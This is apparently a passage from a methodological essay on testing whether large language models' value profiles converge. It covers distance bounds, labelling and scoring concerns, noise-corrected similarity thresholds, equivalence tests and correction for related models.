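The average profiles of Tencent's Hunyuan-7B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than twice as far apart as those of any two countries. The published distances from the human mean are 0.410 for Hunyuan-7B and 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two models must be at least 1.505 − 0.410 = 1.095 apart. The average profiles of any two countries are at most 0.484 apart, because the difference in means can't exceed the full Wasserstein distance.

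If we repeat this subtraction for every pair of models in the table, we find that at least 40 of the 231 pairs are farther apart than any two countries. The same is true of at least 13 of the 66 pairs among the 12 closed models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most fully crystallized. These counts are minimums because two models at similar distances from the human mean could still be far from each other. For example, DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2 are 0.920 and 0.945 from the human mean, so they could be anywhere from 0.025 to 1.865 apart.

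The researchers themselves write that "Different LLMs Hold Different Values", and that successive versions of a model can differ. Their case for a shared core rests largely on maps that reduce the ten values to two dimensions, in which models form tight groups at the edge of the human population. These maps were made with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve distances between far-apart points. Distances between models in the original ten dimensions would be much better evidence, and should be easy to calculate from the released data.

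The table does contain some evidence of a shared direction. Stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge) is among the three highest values of 11 of the 12 closed models, but not of people overall. Six of those 11 models are from OpenAI, and the other five are from four other developers. Stimulation is in the top three for only four of the ten open models. Zhang and colleagues also sorted people into five types. Nine of the 12 closed models, but only one of the ten open models, were closest to the rarest type, which covers 10.5% of respondents.

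The evidence for a trend is weaker. The researchers report that larger and later models form denser clouds, but in the main table the average spread on the two-dimensional map is 0.159 for closed models and 0.110 for the smaller open ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the widest spreads, at 0.453 and 0.480. Even a clear decline in spread would show only that individual models had become more consistent across prompts, since each could be settling on different values from the others.

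### Whether the scores measure the ten values

The World Values Survey questions were not written to produce these ten scores, so the researchers had to decide which values each question measures. They had five language models label the questions and took a majority vote. Several of the labellers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also models under test.

Some labels are hard to defend. All five labellers assigned the values stimulation and conformity to a question about how important friends are, although concern for people close to you is the core of benevolence. Answering that friends are very important therefore raises a model's stimulation score. If many labels are like this, the closed models' shared emphasis on stimulation may partly result from the labelling.

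The human results raise the same doubt. Power is the second-highest value worldwide in Zhang and colleagues' data, but Schwartz and Bardi found it consistently last using a survey designed to measure these values. *Large Language Model Psychometrics (2025)*, a review of earlier tests, reports that models show a broadly prosocial profile on questionnaires designed for people. But in the new scores, benevolence is among the top three values for only one of the 12 closed models.

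The scoring formulas also differ. The formula for people averages the answers to all the questions assigned to a value, while the formula for models adds up the answers and gives some questions a negative sign. If the actual calculations followed these formulas, part of the gap between the means would come from scoring. Scoring both groups with the same formula would show whether it does.

The minimum distances between models hold even if the human mean is wrong, because the subtraction works with any fixed reference point. The comparison with countries, however, requires people and models to be on the same scale. If they are not, the models still differ from one another by the amounts calculated above, but we can't say whether those differences are larger than the differences between countries.

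## From a similarity score to a verdict of convergence

The same models can be far more alike than chance predicts, more alike than individual people are to each other, and no more alike than countries are to each other. Whether the models count as having converged depends on which comparison sets the threshold, so a researcher has to choose one and defend the choice.

An invented data set shows how much the choice matters. Eight models, two from each of four developers, choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 200. The average correlation between two models' profiles, across all 28 pairs of models, is 0.70.

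| Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Outcomes shuffled freely | near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for one pair |
| Outcomes shuffled within topics | near 0.50 |
| Two measurements of the same model | 0.88 |
| Random sets of eight people | average between 0.36 and 0.55 in 95% of sets |

### Four possible thresholds

The free shuffle sets the lowest threshold. A similarity of 0.70 would be ten standard deviations above the shuffled average even for a single pair, and an average over 28 pairs varies far less (0.07/√28, or about 0.013). The models' preferences are therefore certainly related, but obvious agreement alone would be enough to pass this test.

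The shuffle within topics supports the stronger claim that the models agree about more than which topics they favour. Their similarity exceeds this null by 0.20. Two measurements of one model correlate at only 0.88, so even eight identical models would have exceeded it by 0.38. The eight models therefore cover 53% (0.20/0.38) of the distance between this null and complete agreement. Some of that agreement may still be obvious, because this shuffle controls for topic but not desirability.

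The human range supports the claim that models are more alike than people. The eight models are above this range, since only about 2.5% of the human sets average more than 0.55. Questions with obvious answers are less of a problem here because they make people's answers more similar too. But the threshold doesn't show what the models agree on. Models can be more alike than people whether they match the average person, as Huang and colleagues found, or are far from that average, as Zhang and colleagues report in *Do LLMs Have Values?*

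Only a rise in similarity over time shows convergence in the literal sense of becoming more alike. Suppose the same developers' previous models averaged 0.50 on these outcomes, compared with 0.70 today. If two measurements of an older model correlated at only 0.60, the older models' true similarity was 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. Today's figure is 0.70/0.88, or 0.80, so noise explains the entire rise. If a rise survived this correction, the researcher would still need a content-matched null for each generation, because obvious agreement can rise too. Mazeika and colleagues reported a trend in cosine similarity across capability, not time, and applied neither correction.

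### If people answered fewer questions

The comparison with people assumes that their profiles are as reliable as the models'. Suppose that each person had answered only one-sixth as many questions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.88 falls to

(0.88/6) / (1 − 0.88 × 5/6) = 0.55.

For a fair comparison, we shorten the models' test to the length of the human one. Their average correlation drops to 0.80 × 0.55, or 0.44, which is near the middle of the human range. We can no longer say that the models are more alike than people, although their values have not changed.

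The verdict changes if the reliability of people's profiles falls below about 0.69, because 0.80 × 0.69 is 0.55, the top of the human range. If people answer each question as consistently as models do, they reach that reliability with about 30% as many answers. The comparisons with shuffled outcomes are unaffected because they don't involve people.

### Effect sizes that travel between studies

A correlation of 0.70 is hard to compare with a figure from another study because it depends on the questions, the noise and the similarity measure. It is more informative to express the models' similarity relative to that of people who answered the same questions.

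One way to compare the models with people is to report a percentile, which is the share of random sets of people, each as large as the set of models, that are less alike than the models. Another is to divide the variance between models by the variance between people. If we standardize every profile to a variance of 1, the variance between respondents, averaged over outcomes, is 1 − r̄, where r̄ is their average correlation. For the models, r̄ is 0.80 after correction for noise, so the variance is 0.20. For people, we take the middle of the range, 0.455. If their reliability is 0.88, the corrected correlation is 0.455 / 0.88 = 0.52 and the variance is 0.48. The variance between models is then 42% of the variance between people.

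| | People answered as many questions as models | People answered one-sixth as many |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a person's profile | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Models' average correlation at that length | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Percentile among sets of eight people | above 99 | about 36 |
| Variance between models / variance between people | 0.42 | 1.2 |

The percentile is easy to understand, but it is the same for a correlation of 0.70 as for one of 0.90 if no set of people reaches either. It also depends on the number of models, because averages over larger sets vary less. The variance ratio has neither problem, but it becomes unstable when most of the variance between people is noise.

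Both effect sizes depend on which people provide the reference. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. For 14 categories, Parikh compared each model's most frequent answer with the first answers of American undergraduates from around 2004. The effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally common answers that would be just as diverse, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Parikh expects that a broader population would give more varied answers, which would make the same models look even more uniform. (These are choices of words, so they show how to report such a comparison but are not evidence about values.)

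### Showing that two things are the same

A claim that models are as varied as people, or that they share nothing beyond a content-matched null, needs an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The usual choice is two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher states a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. To reject it, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that this moves the burden of proof to whoever claims that two things are the same.

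In the version of the example with short tests, the models average 0.44 and the people 0.455. The human range implies a standard deviation of about 0.048 for sets of eight. If sets of models vary as much, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. With a margin of 0.05, we can't claim either that models and people are equally alike or that they differ. With only eight models, we couldn't claim that they are equally alike even if the observed difference were zero, because the interval extends 0.08 on each side. With a margin of 0.10, the result would be borderline.

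The same procedure can test whether the eight models hold the same values. For this test, the average correlation between models should be compared with 0.88, the correlation between two measurements of one model. The average is 0.70, well below that.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of network designs by their prediction error and found five pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 and all ten with a margin of 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) handled this problem well. It compared eight models using a margin of 5 percentage points, set in advance, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7.

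A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four of 12 models did significantly better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, so they also passed the equivalence test.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data when the true difference is close to the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the test has to detect the gap between them, so the required number of items grows without limit as that gap approaches zero. If the true difference is half the margin, a study needs roughly four times as many items as it would if the true difference were zero.

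Many studies set no margin in advance, but their confidence intervals still show which differences we can rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from declarations of equivalence. For example, the physician study rules out that the models are less than 44% as diverse as the physicians.

### Related models

Confidence intervals are too narrow if they treat related models as independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence on exam questions by calculating how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33%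 at random. The random baseline is easy to exceed because all models tend to choose certain wrong options.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the possible causes. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. But two Hugging Face models of average accuracy, with different developers and architectures, would agree on about 40% of their shared errors, so relatedness explains only a small part of the agreement.

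Developer names don't reveal every relationship between models. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Counting them as two independent models would probably be a mistake.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, arranged such relationships in a ladder. From closest to most distant, a model's partner could be:

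- the model itself
- a seed variant, trained on the same data in a different random order
- the base or instruction-tuned version of the same model
- another model from the same family
- an unrelated model

The study gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded how much higher a probability each model assigned to the grammatical one. It then correlated these differences between models. More closely related models generally had higher correlations, and every type of relationship except seed variants (p = 0.27) produced significantly lower correlations than a model has with itself. The result for seed variants doesn't prove that they are equivalent, especially since only one family, OLMo, included any.

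These correlations concern grammar, so we can't use them as thresholds for values, but a study of values could build a similar set of reference points. Seed variants would be a useful upper reference because they show how alike two separately trained models are when only the random seed differs. If unrelated models' values were nearly as similar as those of seed variants, developers' different choices would be having little effect on values.

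### How many independent models a study has

The design effect, which we used earlier for repeated answers, also applies to panels of models. If the errors of k models correlate at ρ on average, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.6. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across the three data sets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the models' figure to 1.9, because the best models tended to make mistakes on the same hard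 items.

Using judges from different developers reduces correlated errors more in some studies than in others. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was only about 0.05 higher within families than across them.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to about two independent votes when errors were counted against a single correct answer. The same panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people at reproducing the spread of human answers, and to 4.2 to 6.5 people in how varied its departures from that spread were.

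These figures show how many separate opinions a user gets from a panel, but using them to discount evidence of convergence would be circular, because the high correlation behind them is itself the finding. For our eight models, a ρ of 0.70 gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.70), or 1.4 independent models. Extra similarity between models from the same developer does weaken the evidence.

Suppose the four pairs of models from the same developer correlate at 0.82 on average and the other 24 pairs at 0.68, which gives the overall average of 0.70. Models from one developer then share (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 44%, of what distinguishes them from models in general. With two models per developer, the eight models provide as much evidence as 8/1.44, or 5.6, independent models. Twenty models from the same four developers would provide only as much evidence as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.44), or about seven, independent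 models.

### Resampling by family

Because pairs that share a model are not independent, Tieman and Markou calculated their confidence intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. Resampling by family also accounts for similarity within families. The researcher draws developers at random with replacement, includes all the models from each one drawn, averages the correlations between models from different developers, and repeats this many times. The average must exclude pairs from the same developer because a developer drawn twice would otherwise add comparisons of a model with itself.

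Four developers allow only 35 different draws, so it is simpler to leave out one developer at a time. Suppose this changes our average of 0.68 to 0.66, 0.67, 0.69 and 0.70 in turn. All four exceed 0.55, so the models are above the human range whichever developer we leave out. The jackknife, a standard method for turning such figures into a confidence interval, gives an interval of about 0.59 to 0.77. Parikh also left out one family at a time, which barely changed the ranking of the 105 models by how conventional their answers were.

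To test a claim about a trend, a researcher can restrict the shuffling of scores to models of the same family. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) did this with 21 models from five families. It tested whether four measures of how much a model's internal representations overlap between languages predict how well its skills transfer between languages. Only one measure still predicted transfer after controls for size, family and task. Another had seemed to predict it mainly because some families scored higher than others on both the measure and transfer. A trend in value similarity could arise in the same way if the most capable models in a study come from a few similar families.

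### Whether to fix a threshold in advance

No single correlation can serve as the threshold for every study. In our example, a true similarity of 0.80 appears as 0.70 on a long test and 0.44 on a short one. Thresholds for text embeddings have a similar problem, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* argues that "a similarity threshold without a null distribution is not a measurement". A fixed threshold also exaggerates small differences. Averages of 0.54 and 0.56 fall on opposite sides of our human limit, but the difference is too small for any realistic study to detect.

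A researcher who sets no threshold can choose the comparison after seeing the results. Parikh's analysis of 58 models from six developers shows how much that choice can change the result. Newer models gave more conventional answers, with a p-value of 0.042. Leaving out Anthropic's latest models lowered it to 0.001, while comparing only models of the same size class raised it to 0.42. Parikh describes that exclusion as exploratory and does not claim a general trend.

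The verdict depends just as much on the choice of null model. Parikh also tested all 5,460 pairs of models for unusual similarity. A simple null flagged 259 pairs. A second null, which accounted for how often each model avoids the most common answer, flagged 515. A third, which also accounted for how rare those other answers tend to be, flagged none, though Parikh warns that this test could easily miss real similarity between two models.

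The best solution is to fix the rule in advance and calculate the threshold from the data. For example, a researcher could commit to claiming convergence only if models from different developers are more alike than 95% of equally large sets of people, on tests of equal reliability, and if this still holds when any one developer is left out. In our example, the threshold is about 0.53 on the long test, which the models pass. If people answered only one-sixth as many questions, the models' 0.44 would fall short.

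The 95% figure is arbitrary, but a researcher who sets it before seeing the data can't use it to favour a result. Margins for equivalence tests are easier to justify on substantive grounds. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. A study of values could similarly compare the similarity of two people from the same country with that of two people from different countries, and choose a margin smaller than the difference.
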